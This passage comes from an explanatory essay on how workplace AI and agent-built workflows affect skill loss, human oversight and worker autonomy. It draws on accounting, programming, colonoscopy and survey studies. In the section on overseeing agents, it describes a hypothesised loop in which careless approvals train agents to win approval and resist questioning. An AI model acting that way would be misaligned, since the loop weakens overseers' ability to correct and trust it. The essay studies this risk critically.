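| The worker never acquired the skill | A clerk hired after the workflow started has never matched an invoice | Teaching from the beginning |
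| The worker has the skill but isn't using it | A clerk who could easily spot an overcharge no longer looks for one | More time, or a reason to pay attention |

One test of unaided performance isn't enough to distinguish between these. A researcher would need to measure the same people before the automation was introduced, while they were using it, and some time after it was removed. Few studies do all three.

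### An accounting firm that forgot how to do a task

The case closest to the clerk's comes from an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. For *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues held 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them at the firm, between 2016 and 2020. They set out to study automation more generally and discovered the loss of skill by accident, when three experienced accountants said they were struggling with work that software used to do.

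The work was fixed asset accounting, which involves tracking how the value of a client's buildings, machines and vehicles falls over time. It is difficult because a company's accounts and its tax return can follow different rules, and the accountant must keep track of the differences from year to year. In 2008, the firm bought software that did the calculations and produced finished tax reports. With it, errors became rare, and the tax office had few questions.

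Over the next seven years, the accountants stopped doing three things that had maintained their knowledge. They no longer followed how the software reached its figures, although it had a function that explained them. They lost interest in changes to the tax rules, and one recalled not paying attention during internal training because the software already took the rules into account. They also sent reports to the tax office without examining them. When the office asked a question, one accountant pasted in the answer the software suggested.

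In 2015, senior managers replaced the firm's accounting systems with a single system that had no functions for fixed assets. The one employee responsible for keeping up with the rules left soon afterwards. Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounting and tax figures, because the old software had done this automatically and the accountants didn't know it was part of the job. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's supplier.

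The accountants then rebuilt the skill by working backwards from old spreadsheets, studying the software manual and tax law, attending compulsory training and writing their own guides. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the system changed.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as two loops that reinforce each other. An accountant who relies on good software becomes complacent, pays less attention, and loses skill, which makes the task harder to do by hand and the software more attractive. Meanwhile, the firm sees better results and stops insisting that people maintain their knowledge. The explanation fits the interviews, but the researchers couldn't test it because nobody had measured the accountants' skills and people were recalling events from years earlier. Two of the accountants had also joined around the time the software arrived, so part of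 their apparent loss was knowledge they had never fully acquired.

The software followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent. The clerk's workflow also follows fixed rules once an agent has built it. The clerk's successors could just as easily overlook a step nobody had told them about, such as phoning new suppliers.

### Programmers who did the task without learning it

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence that AI can stop people acquiring a skill. Its 52 participants were programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, using the instructions and web searches. Half, chosen at random, could also use an AI chat assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone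 then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, which the researchers equate to two grade points. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors, the skill people need most when they supervise AI-written code. This is probably because the group without AI had more practice. Its typical member ran into three errors and had to resolve them, while the typical member of the AI group ran into one.

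AI didn't reliably save time either. All 26 participants with AI finished both tasks, compared with 22 of the 26 without it, but the difference in average time was small enough to be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
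|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

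These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant. People who were keener to learn may have asked more questions and would have scored well anyway. The table is therefore a good source of ideas for learning with AI, but weak evidence that any one method works. People who retyped the AI's code by hand did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it, so being busy with the code apparently wasn't enough to learn from it.

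The session took about an hour, nobody tested what participants remembered a month later, and their jobs didn't depend on knowing Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents require less participation, but they didn't test this. They did the work at or with Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so a commercial interest is unlikely to explain an unfavourable result.

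An office worker has even less reason to learn from a build than these programmers had, because they want the invoices paid and don't expect to be tested on how the automation works.

### Doctors working without their AI

The most widely reported evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others.

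The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

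It is less clear that AI caused the drop. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer growths. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

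Another figure in the study supports this caution. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. The difference could be chance. But if the AI was helping at all, the lower rate suggests that the patients or the working conditions had also changed.

Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something practised for an average of nearly 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which would mean they still have the skill but don't fully use it.

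A newer trial fits this reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. It counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth) of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
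|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once the researchers accounted for differences between patients, neither group was reliably better or worse after AI than before it. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often, five more often, and two about as often.

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. This is plausible, but the studies also differed in their patients, software and measures. The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out a loss. By a rough calculation, the margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase.

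Evidence from medicine is still limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which the Norwegian researchers discuss, doctors' unaided detection rates held steady after AI was introduced. Doctors who already found many growths improved faster, though they might have improved anyway.

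### Support staff who kept their gains

The best evidence against deskilling comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of about 5,000 customer support staff at a software company. Many of them received a tool that suggested replies during live chats with customers. Shen and Tamkin cite the study for its main result, a 15% average rise in the number of problems staff resolved. The tool also sometimes broke down, which accidentally tested the staff's skill without it.

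During these outages, staff who had been using the tool still finished chats faster than they had before it was introduced. The improvement was greater among those who had followed the suggestions closely. Staff had apparently learned something from the suggestions, because if they had only been relying on them, their performance should have fallen back during the outages.

This is a large study of people doing their real jobs, which makes it stronger in some ways than an hour-long experiment. But finishing a chat quickly doesn't necessarily mean handling it well, and the outages show only how staff coped with familiar work for a limited time. They don't show whether staff could handle an unusual problem after years with the tool, which is the situation Bainbridge worried about.

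Other studies have found that the benefits disappear when people stop using the AI. Shen and Tamkin describe one in which consultants without technical training did better at data science with AI but lost that improvement without it. Its researchers therefore compared the AI to an exoskeleton. In another, AI improved people's work on tasks such as writing a welcome email, but they did no better on later tasks they did alone.

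### Which uses of AI teach?

The support staff and the accountants both worked with reliable software for a long time, but the support staff gained skills while the accountants lost them. Their daily work probably explains much of the difference. A support worker read each suggestion, decided whether to send it, and saw how the customer responded, which is a kind of practice with a good example each time. The accountants entered some data and received a finished report, and the tax office rarely commented on it.

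The programmers' results are consistent with this. Those who asked AI about concepts still had to write the code and fix their own errors, while those who had AI write the code or fix the errors skipped practice that would have taught them something. People seem more likely to learn from using AI when they still make the decisions they will later need to make alone, and find out whether those decisions were right.

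The Norwegian trial shows that this isn't enough. Less experienced doctors still carried out every examination themselves, and they found more polyps while the AI marked them on the screen. But the trial found no reliable sign that they had learned to spot more without it. A box around a polyp shows the doctor where to look without explaining how to recognize the polyp, so it may teach less than a well-written reply does. This is a guess, since nobody has compared the two kinds of help directly.

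People don't always use the explanations they are offered. The accountants' software could show how it had processed each asset, but the accountants rarely looked. The programmers who learned most had asked for explanations themselves.

An agent-built workflow gives the clerk little of this practice by default. It matches invoices when the clerk isn't there, and nobody sees the matches it gets right. The clerk would get some practice from the exceptions list by guessing what should happen to each invoice before reading why the workflow held it, but would get none by asking an agent to clear the list.

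### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that overseeing agents damages the abilities that oversight requires, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument runs as follows:

1. Someone overseeing an agent needs knowledge of the task, an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing, and the willingness to question it.
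2. People who use AI heavily have fewer occasions to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and solve problems, so these abilities weaken. Beginners may never develop them.
3. Overseers then fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent answer or assuming that the agent followed its plan.
4. Developers use people's approvals to evaluate and train AI systems. If tired overseers approve whatever reads well, training may produce agents that are better at winning approval and harder to question.
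5. Oversight then becomes weaker still, and the cycle repeats.

Researchers have measured some of these links and only inferred others.

| Link | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People learn less when AI does the work | The experiment with 52 programmers | Measured, over about an hour |
| Long use of automation weakens existing skills | The accounting firm and the colonoscopy studies | Mixed |
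| Overseers rely on shortcuts | Interviews with developers | Reported by the developers themselves |
| Overseeing is itself what causes the damage | None that separates overseeing from giving up the task | Inferred |
| Poor approvals train agents to be more persuasive | A proposed mechanism | Hypothesis, which its proponents call "potential" |

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who used AI to write essays. Those people were handing over their own writing, not supervising an agent. Also, a change in brain activity during a task doesn't show that someone has lost an ability.

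The weakest part of the argument is the claim that overseeing automation causes the loss of skill. The clerk loses practice at matching invoices because the workflow now does the matching, whether or not anyone supervises it. Careful supervision might even slow the loss. The accountants had to examine the software's reports, and their knowledge faded as they stopped doing so. It returned when they began checking figures by hand again. Their experience suggests that people lose skills when they oversee carelessly or not at all. This claim is narrower than the paper's slogan but better supported.

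Overseeing can wear down attention, however. Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and Bainbridge cites experiments in which even motivated people couldn't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. This tiredness passes after a rest, unlike the loss of a skill, which takes practice to restore.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider three objections, including that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions and the person has to follow a plan with many steps as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The Norwegian trial gives the objection some support, since doctors showed no clear loss of skill after a period of AI use, although they did the examinations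 themselves throughout.

The three researchers partly agree with those who argue that better tools and explanations will solve the problem, and they include better tools among their own remedies. But they point out that explanations can be wrong, can make people trust a system too much, and require abilities that heavy AI use may weaken. Helpful tools can also go unused, as the accountants' explanation function did.

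The remaining objection is that people won't need to oversee agents once AI reliably does what users want. The researchers reply that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, that current rules require human oversight, and that different users want conflicting things. Training on people's ratings won't necessarily make AI more reliable, because people tend to prefer agreeable, confident answers.

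Better agents would still reduce the number of faults that someone has to catch, and for many office tasks this benefit may outweigh the loss of skill. But a clerk whose workflow fails once a year gets only one day of practice a year, so greater reliability again leaves people less prepared to take over, which is the irony Bainbridge described.

### When does losing a skill do no harm?

People have always lost skills to machines, often without regret. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the examples of handwriting, which declined with typing, and manual gear changing, which declined with automatic transmissions. They point out that maintaining an obsolete skill takes time that could go into learning a useful one. One accountant they interviewed saw no danger in relying on the software, because it worked. She was right for seven years, and the firm saved a lot of tedious work.

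Her firm got into trouble because managers removed the software while the accountants were still legally responsible for the work. So it matters whether the automation might become unavailable, and how long the work can wait if it does. Bainbridge made a similar point about industrial plants. If a plant can be shut down simply and cheaply, the system can do this itself and the operator doesn't have to step in. An aircraft in flight can't just shut down. Most invoices can wait a few days, so an accounts office could get through a short breakdown even if nobody there remembered how to match them.

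How quickly people could relearn the task or find a substitute also matters. Someone could probably learn to match simple invoices in a week, whereas the accountants needed about two years to recover much of what they had lost. A firm may also be able to hire help, as theirs did, although relying on a supplier's consultants gives the supplier more power over the price. Increasingly, another AI agent could take over when a workflow fails. The invoices would get paid without anyone matching them by hand, but someone would still have to tell the new agent the office's rules and notice if it got them wrong.

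The clerk can therefore forget some parts of the job without much harm. Few people would miss knowing how to copy amounts from an invoice into the purchasing system, and a spreadsheet can do the subtraction. Forgetting what counts as a suspicious invoice, why the office phones new suppliers, or which suppliers tend to overcharge would be much worse, because the clerk needs that knowledge to correct the workflow as well as to replace it. But people often pick up that knowledge while doing routine work like copying amounts. A clerk who has typed in Harlow's invoices every month for years knows what one normally looks like.

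## How much say workers keep over their own work

Job autonomy is a worker's freedom to decide how to do their job, including their methods, the order of their tasks, their pace and, in some jobs, their goals. Before the invoice workflow existed, the accounts clerk could save an awkward invoice for a quiet afternoon, or overlook a small overcharge from a supplier that always corrected its mistakes. The workflow processes invoices as they arrive and applies the same rule to all of them.

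Autonomy and steering overlap, but a worker can have one without the other. A clerk may be free to organise the rest of the day despite being unable to edit the workflow. Another may have permission to edit it but have to spend the day clearing its exceptions list. Still, automating a task gives the decisions within it to whoever sets the automation's rules. If someone other than the clerk sets them, the clerk has lost some autonomy over paying invoices, even if the workflow frees time for other work.

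### How researchers measure autonomy

Researchers mostly measure autonomy by asking workers about it. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they were free to decide how to do a particular task. The question draws on a long-established model of what makes work motivating. In *AI in the Workplace*, Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026) list the model's other factors: the variety of skills a job uses, whether the worker completes a whole piece of work, how much the work matters, and feedback.

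A single rating can hide changes that cancel out. The clerk might gain freedom over the order of the day's tasks, lose freedom over how to do them, and give the same score as before. People can also feel in control when they aren't, like the participants in Yan's experiment who let through many actions they hadn't asked for.

In a survey of about 2,200 workers, *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026) found that people at higher job levels generally had more autonomy, although job level explained only about 4% of the variation. This complicates comparisons between AI users and non-users. If workers in jobs with more autonomy adopt AI sooner, surveys will show that AI users have more autonomy even if AI has not affected it.

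What workers want from AI, what they report about using it and what it has changed are therefore separate questions. Researchers know much more about the first two than about what AI has changed.

### What workers would hand over

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) describes WORKBank, a database built at Stanford University that is the most detailed record of workers' wishes. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations rated 844 computer-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of their jobs, each rating only tasks they knew. For each task, they first considered whether they enjoyed it and whether they feared losing their job. They then rated how much they would want an AI system to do the task for them if it could do it completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

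For 46.1% of the tasks, the average answer was above 3 ("moderately"). Some tasks take much longer than others, so these may not add up to nearly half of the working day. Only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and about 6% averaged 2 or less. Workers who were at least moderately willing to hand over a task most often said it would free their time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3, and some workers there wanted help with repetitive chores but not with creating content.

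Shao and colleagues also asked how much human involvement each task would need, using a five-level Human Agency Scale.

| Level | What the person contributes |
|---|---|
| H1 | Nothing, because the AI agent does the whole task |
| H2 | A little input, which improves the result |
| H3 | An equal share of the work, with a better result than either would achieve alone |
| H4 | Input without which the agent can't complete the task |
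| H5 | Continuous involvement |

In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often chose H3, an equal partnership. Separately, 52 AI experts rated the level feasible with the technology of the time. Workers and experts chose the same level for 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5% of tasks, and less for about a quarter. In 16 occupations, including travel agents and proofreaders, the experts' most common rating was H1.

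Shao and colleagues interpret the workers' ratings as the level of involvement they want. But the survey asked how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively", so someone who doubted the AI's accuracy might choose H4 without wanting to be involved. In recorded interviews, 28% of participants expressed fears or negative feelings about AI, and their most common concern was that it wasn't reliable. But others said they wanted to keep control of decisions or creative work. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, and would probably give today's agents more H1 ratings than they gave those of early 2025.

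Workers may want individual tasks automated but dislike the job that remains. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study of an organisation that automated its simpler customer service requests. Staff found the emotional support they now gave customers more meaningful, but they missed the easy requests, which had given them a break. The clerk might similarly be glad to hand over each routine invoice but dislike spending the whole day on disputes.

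### Tasks that feel pointless

People are more willing to delegate work they find pointless. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) had 202 US workers rate 171 tasks from their own occupations. Five statements measured how pointless a task felt, including one that nothing important would change if the worker stopped doing it. Processing loan applications and preparing legal documents scored high, while planning fundraising events scored low.

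When a task's pointlessness score was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average task and one that feels more pointless than five in six tasks), workers' wish to have AI do it was 0.39 points higher on the five-point scale. They also rated the human involvement it needed about 0.22 points lower. The same people gave all the ratings in one survey, so a general dislike of a task could have influenced every answer about it.

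For tasks they found pointless, workers preferred fast, simple AI and cared less about whether it could explain itself or adapt. That preference could make the resulting automation harder to control. A clerk bored by invoice matching may accept a workflow without asking how it works, and then not know which rule to change when it starts paying overcharges.

Ghia and colleagues acknowledge that a task can feel pointless and still be useful. Phoning every new supplier to confirm its bank details probably feels like bureaucracy, but it can stop a fraud. If a clerk delegated or dropped tasks purely by how pointless they felt, those calls might be among the first to go.

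### Can AI do the tasks that give workers freedom?

Ranjit and colleagues studied how workers feel about the tasks that AI is likely to affect. They found that these tasks tended to give workers more freedom, happiness and room for new ideas. Tasks less exposed to AI relied more on emotional awareness, relationships and meeting people in person.

A task counts as exposed if current or near-future AI could plausibly do it or greatly speed it up. Ranjit and colleagues took their scores from the AI Impact Index, which matches patents for AI inventions to descriptions of work tasks. They classed a task as likely to be exposed if its score was above the 75th percentile, meaning higher than three-quarters of the scores. They then compared 3,179 such tasks with 2,349 that were unlikely to be exposed, using a model that can be written as:

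rating = baseline + β × exposure + sector + occupation + error

Exposure is 1 for tasks in the exposed group and 0 for the others, so β is the average difference in ratings between the two groups, after adjusting for some sectors and occupations having higher ratings overall. The researchers reported a difference only if it was statistically reliable and at least 0.1 points on the five-point scale, which is a small difference.

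The study surveyed 202 workers about 171 tasks, then had GPT-4o, an AI model from OpenAI, imitate workers to rate 10,131 tasks. The survey is apparently the same one that Ghia and colleagues used, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. GPT-4o's ratings differed from people's by 1.1 points on average, not much more than people differed from each other. Random errors of that size would largely cancel out over thousands of tasks, but a consistent bias would not. For instance, if the model tended to assume that technical work offers a lot of freedom, it could create a difference that workers wouldn't report. When the researchers used only the human ratings, they still found six of the study's seven differences, including the one in freedom but not the one in creativity.

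A task can be exposed to AI without being automated. A patent shows that someone has invented a relevant technology, not that an employer has bought it or that workers have stopped doing the task. One exposed task in the study is an art director's basic layout design. Its exposure score would be the same whether the art director used AI to produce ten rough layouts and chose freely among them or had to tidy up whatever layout the company's system produced.

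The finding challenges the idea that AI will mainly remove the dull parts of work. WORKBank also challenges it, since workers' desire to automate a task was only weakly related to experts' ratings of whether AI could do it (a correlation of 0.17, where 1 would be a perfect match). Employers who automate whatever AI can do will therefore automate some tasks that workers would rather keep.

Software can also limit workers' discretion in tasks it only assists. Ranjit and colleagues asked 197 developers how they would design AI for the same tasks, and found that the developers leaned towards stricter systems than workers wanted. The gap was wide in education and management, where people often have to make exceptions, such as accepting a student's late coursework.

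### When AI advises, decides or directs

Workers who already use AI describe quite different amounts of control. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 US workers at their workplaces for about 90 minutes each. Six were doctors, five worked in banking, and five had jobs where an AI system scheduled work or made recommendations they were expected to follow. The researchers describe the AI as an assistant, an arbiter or a manager.

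| AI's role | Who decides | What the worker has to do | What workers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant to doctors | The doctor | Make the decision and answer for it | Warnings about when the AI may be unreliable, and reasons to check against their own |
| Arbiter of loan applications | The AI system | Explain the decision to the customer | Reasons they could pass on, and a way to add missing facts |
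| Manager of schedules and choices | The AI system, by default | Follow the system or justify departing from it | A view of how it allocates work over time, and a way to challenge it |

The bankers no longer made the decision but were still accountable for it. One couldn't tell a customer why the system had refused them after approving a friend in a very similar situation. Two branch managers described refusals that didn't consider the reason for a past bankruptcy, such as a natural disaster, and the software gave them little opportunity to add it. Lee and colleagues call this mismatch "accountability-authority asymmetry". The clerk would be in the same position if a supplier asked why the workflow had held an invoice and the clerk could neither see the rule nor release the payment.

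The study can't fully separate the effect of the AI's role from that of the worker's profession, because all the doctors had an assistant and all the bankers had an arbiter. Doctors have the training and status to overrule a computer, so they might keep more control over any system. But the case of one senior employee, a recruiting director, suggests that status isn't the whole explanation. The director said the AI's recommendation had become the starting point and that anyone who disagreed had to explain themselves to the team.

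Armstrong and Shah (2026) give a more optimistic account in *Humans in the Loop*. Their group at MIT studied more than 20 companies, mostly large and long-established, between 2023 and 2025. Where these companies used generative AI, workers did less of a task themselves and spent more time checking the AI's version, much as Anthropic's staff now spend more time managing agents. For example, doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients' messages instead of writing the replies themselves.

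Armstrong and Shah found that employees had considerable discretion over how they used AI tools. At one insurer, thousands of staff got access to a chatbot after a ten-minute tutorial and worked out their own uses for it. Employees could also avoid tools they didn't trust. They had less choice about AI features that vendors added to software the company already used.

Many of the interviewees were managers, who may overestimate how much freedom their staff have. Companies also began discussing agents only towards the end of the research. A chatbot leaves workers more discretion than an agent-built workflow, because it acts only when someone asks it a question, while a workflow that pays invoices runs whether or not the clerk finds it helpful.

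Checking an AI's work doesn't guarantee autonomy. A clerk who must approve a payment every ten seconds makes the final decision on each one but has no control over the pace. Armstrong and Shah point out that jobs supervising automated systems vary widely. Nuclear plant operators tend to have interesting, well-paid work, while people who mind factory machines often earn less, in jobs that employers struggle to fill.

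Having little say over AI may also make people less happy at work. Tech Brew's *Workers who have less say in AI adoption report lower job satisfaction* (2025) describes a survey that found the two were linked. But an employer that ignores its staff on AI may ignore them on other matters too, so the survey doesn't show that having little say over AI caused the lower satisfaction.

### Has AI changed how much autonomy workers have?

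To find out how AI affects workers' say over their own work, researchers would need to measure autonomy in the same jobs before and after AI arrived, and compare the change with similar jobs that didn't get AI. Little evidence of this kind exists. The strongest studies of AI adoption focus on other outcomes, and the studies that do measure autonomy can't easily separate cause from effect.

*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, most held in the first half of 2024. Overall, 12% used generative AI for their job, with national rates ranging from under 3% to about a quarter. Henseke compared similar occupations across countries with different levels of AI use, which helps to separate the effect of AI from the tendency of people in fast-changing jobs to adopt it. The comparison showed no clear effect on whether workers said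 that new technology had removed or added tasks in their jobs. Few people were using agents in early 2024, though, and workers can keep the same tasks while losing the freedom to decide how to do them.

Pay and working hours are no better a guide to autonomy. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys on chatbot use to official employment records in Denmark and compared changes over time. New AI-related tasks were widespread, but the effects on earnings and recorded hours were close to zero. The clerk could keep the same salary and hours under the new workflow but have much less discretion over invoices.

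Giering and Kirchner (2025) examined autonomy in *Artificial intelligence and autonomy at work*, using questions from a large German household survey. They found that 38% of workers used AI, and that the link between AI use and autonomy was "merely superficial" without taking workplace conditions into account. People in high-level, non-routine jobs were more likely to use AI, and such jobs tend to offer more freedom anyway.

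Autonomy may also lead to AI use, instead of the other way round. Henseke found that employees in occupations suited to AI were more likely to use it if they had a say in workplace decisions. A worker who can organise their own tasks has more opportunity to try a new tool.

### Who gained discretion and who lost it

Without better measurements, individual cases give some idea of what affects how much say workers keep over their work. One engineer in the MIT study designed mechanical prototypes but also needed to program their electronics. He had tried to learn from online forums, where people were rude to him. With an AI coding tool, he could get answers whenever he wanted and do the programming himself. Staff at a large retailer also gained some independence because an AI app could answer many questions they would otherwise have had to take to a manager.

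Lee and colleagues interviewed two crew members at a multinational chain where an AI system assigned staff to their stations. Someone came in regularly to check that the crew were following the assignments. They would comply for a while after each visit, then go back to arranging things as they liked. One of the two wanted to know why the same colleague was always at the bar, but couldn't see how the system decided. This worker also missed talking to managers and colleagues. When a person sets the schedule, an employee can ask for an exception or find out the reason for an assignment, and those conversations had become rarer.

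The engineer and the shop staff decided when to consult the AI and could ignore its answer without explaining why. The chain's crew and the recruiting director followed the AI by default and had to justify departing from it, while the bankers could barely depart from it. An employer can introduce a system without taking away this freedom as long as overruling it is a normal part of the job, as it was for the doctors.

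Broader surveys fit this pattern. Henseke cites a Danish employee survey from before generative AI, in which Holm and Lorenz found that workers had less autonomy and a more tightly controlled pace when AI directed them instead of informing them. Kirchner, Meyer and Tisch (2023), in *"Digital Taylorism" for some, "digital self-determination" for others?*, found a similar divide in Germany for digital technology in general. The technology was associated with more self-determination in knowledge work, but tended towards closer control in manufacturing and service work. ("Taylorism" is a management style that breaks jobs into closely prescribed steps.) These findings don't prove that the right to ignore a system protects autonomy, since workers who have that right usually have other advantages too.

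Giving one worker more discretion can also cause problems for others. A supply chain analyst told Lee and colleagues that people who ignored the system's output disrupted everyone else's work. In an accounts office, if each clerk applied a different tolerance, suppliers would have reason to complain and an auditor might object.

An agent-built workflow for matching invoices could increase one clerk's autonomy and reduce another's. The clerk who asked for it chose to hand over the task and, with the right permissions, can change how large a discrepancy it accepts or go back to matching invoices by hand. If the finance department then makes all its clerks use the workflow, a colleague who wants to overlook a small overcharge from a reliable supplier must ask someone else to change the rule, or explain why they paid the invoice outside the system.

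## Who in the firm decides what is automated

A clerk who is tired of matching invoices may ask an agent to automate the job, or the finance director may commission an agent-built workflow and tell the clerks to use it. The software may be identical, but who requested it affects who can change how large a mismatch it accepts and who benefits from the hours saved.

A director can pay for testing, connect the workflow to the purchasing system and make every clerk follow the same rules, but may not know that the office phones new suppliers. The clerk knows about these calls but may lack permission to connect the systems or time to maintain the workflow. If only one clerk understands the workflow, the office may struggle to maintain it after that clerk leaves.

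### What happened at 58 companies

*Working with AI*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, gives examples of both routes. In *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, Faisal (2026) describes the sample as 66 anonymous, face-to-face interviews at American businesses ranging from AI start-ups to century-old firms, including law firms, hedge funds and trucking companies. Anthropic chose the 58 companies from among its customers, for variety rather than to represent the economy, so firms that had tried Claude and given it up were probably missing.

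When managers led the automation, they often needed help from the people whose work they wanted to automate. These experts had to write the prompts, design the workflow and judge its output. According to Huxiu, one employee said cooperating would amount to building their own coffin.

Another company introduced an AI tool for reviewing documents. Its managers hoped to double each reviewer's output and cut the next year's hiring needs by more than 90%. Some reviewers could finish a document in two minutes, but others still took more than ten. Managers struggled to persuade staff to accept twice the workload and even considered offering gift cards. The managers could install the tool, but the reviewers still had a lot of influence over the pace of work.

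AI also gave managers new ways to monitor staff. One supervisor began each day with an AI-generated report on employees' workloads and error rates, and could immediately ask why someone had slowed down during a particular hour. Cawley (2026) reports in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched.

Workers in many kinds of jobs built software for themselves. A chemical plant inspector built a filtration monitor, and a former airport operations manager made a program for tracking vehicles. An employee at a building-materials company said a series of small automations had changed their life.

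Even when workers build the tools themselves, management still influences what they can build. Someone has to maintain the tools, and the law firm that dropped its plan for a recruitment dashboard didn't want its recruiting manager to double as a software engineer. It could also buy a ready-made dashboard for $30 to $100 a month. Some companies made it easier for staff to build tools by setting up shared stores of business data and a secure place to run their programs.

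Interviewees tended to value AI most where the company had also reorganised work around it. Some firms merged product management, design, programming and testing into one job. A project manager at a construction company used to phone every site each morning and write a progress report for clients. An agent now does this, which gives the manager time to discuss more important problems with clients. But companies may have reorganised because AI was already proving useful. The same interviewees judged both the value of AI and the amount of change, so their view of one may have influenced their view of the other.

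Of the AI uses for which interviewees named a benefit, 55% increased the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% benefited employees directly, mostly by making work less tedious. Only 1% of the total gave people more rest. These are shares of examples, not of money or hours, and workers can also benefit indirectly if higher output raises their pay.

Two companies had eliminated jobs and laid people off because of automation, and five had dismissed employees who firmly resisted AI. About two-thirds of the companies had reduced hiring.

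### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

Managers and workers can both have the right to make a decision without controlling it in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Its model shows how one person can have formal authority while another has real authority.

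A boss and a subordinate have to choose one of several projects, or none. At first, all the projects look alike to both of them. Each then investigates. The boss learns what every project is worth with probability E and otherwise learns nothing, while the subordinate does the same with probability e. There are three possible outcomes:

1. If the boss is informed, the boss picks their own favourite. This happens with probability E.
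2. If only the subordinate is informed, the boss accepts the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly could turn out much worse. This happens with probability (1 − E)e, which measures the subordinate's real authority.
3. If neither is informed, they choose nothing. This happens with probability (1 − E)(1 − e).

Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, so applying their model to an AI agent goes beyond their results. Suppose the clerk has the right to change the invoice workflow, and its builder, perhaps an agent, understands 90% of the decisions in it. The clerk understands 80% at first, but only 30% after a few years of automation.

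| | Clerk informed about 80% | Clerk informed about 30% |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk decides | 80% | 30% |
| The builder's choice stands | 18% | 63% |
| Neither knows enough to choose | 2% | 7% |

The clerk has the same permissions in both columns, so the firm would conclude that nothing had changed if it looked only at its access settings.

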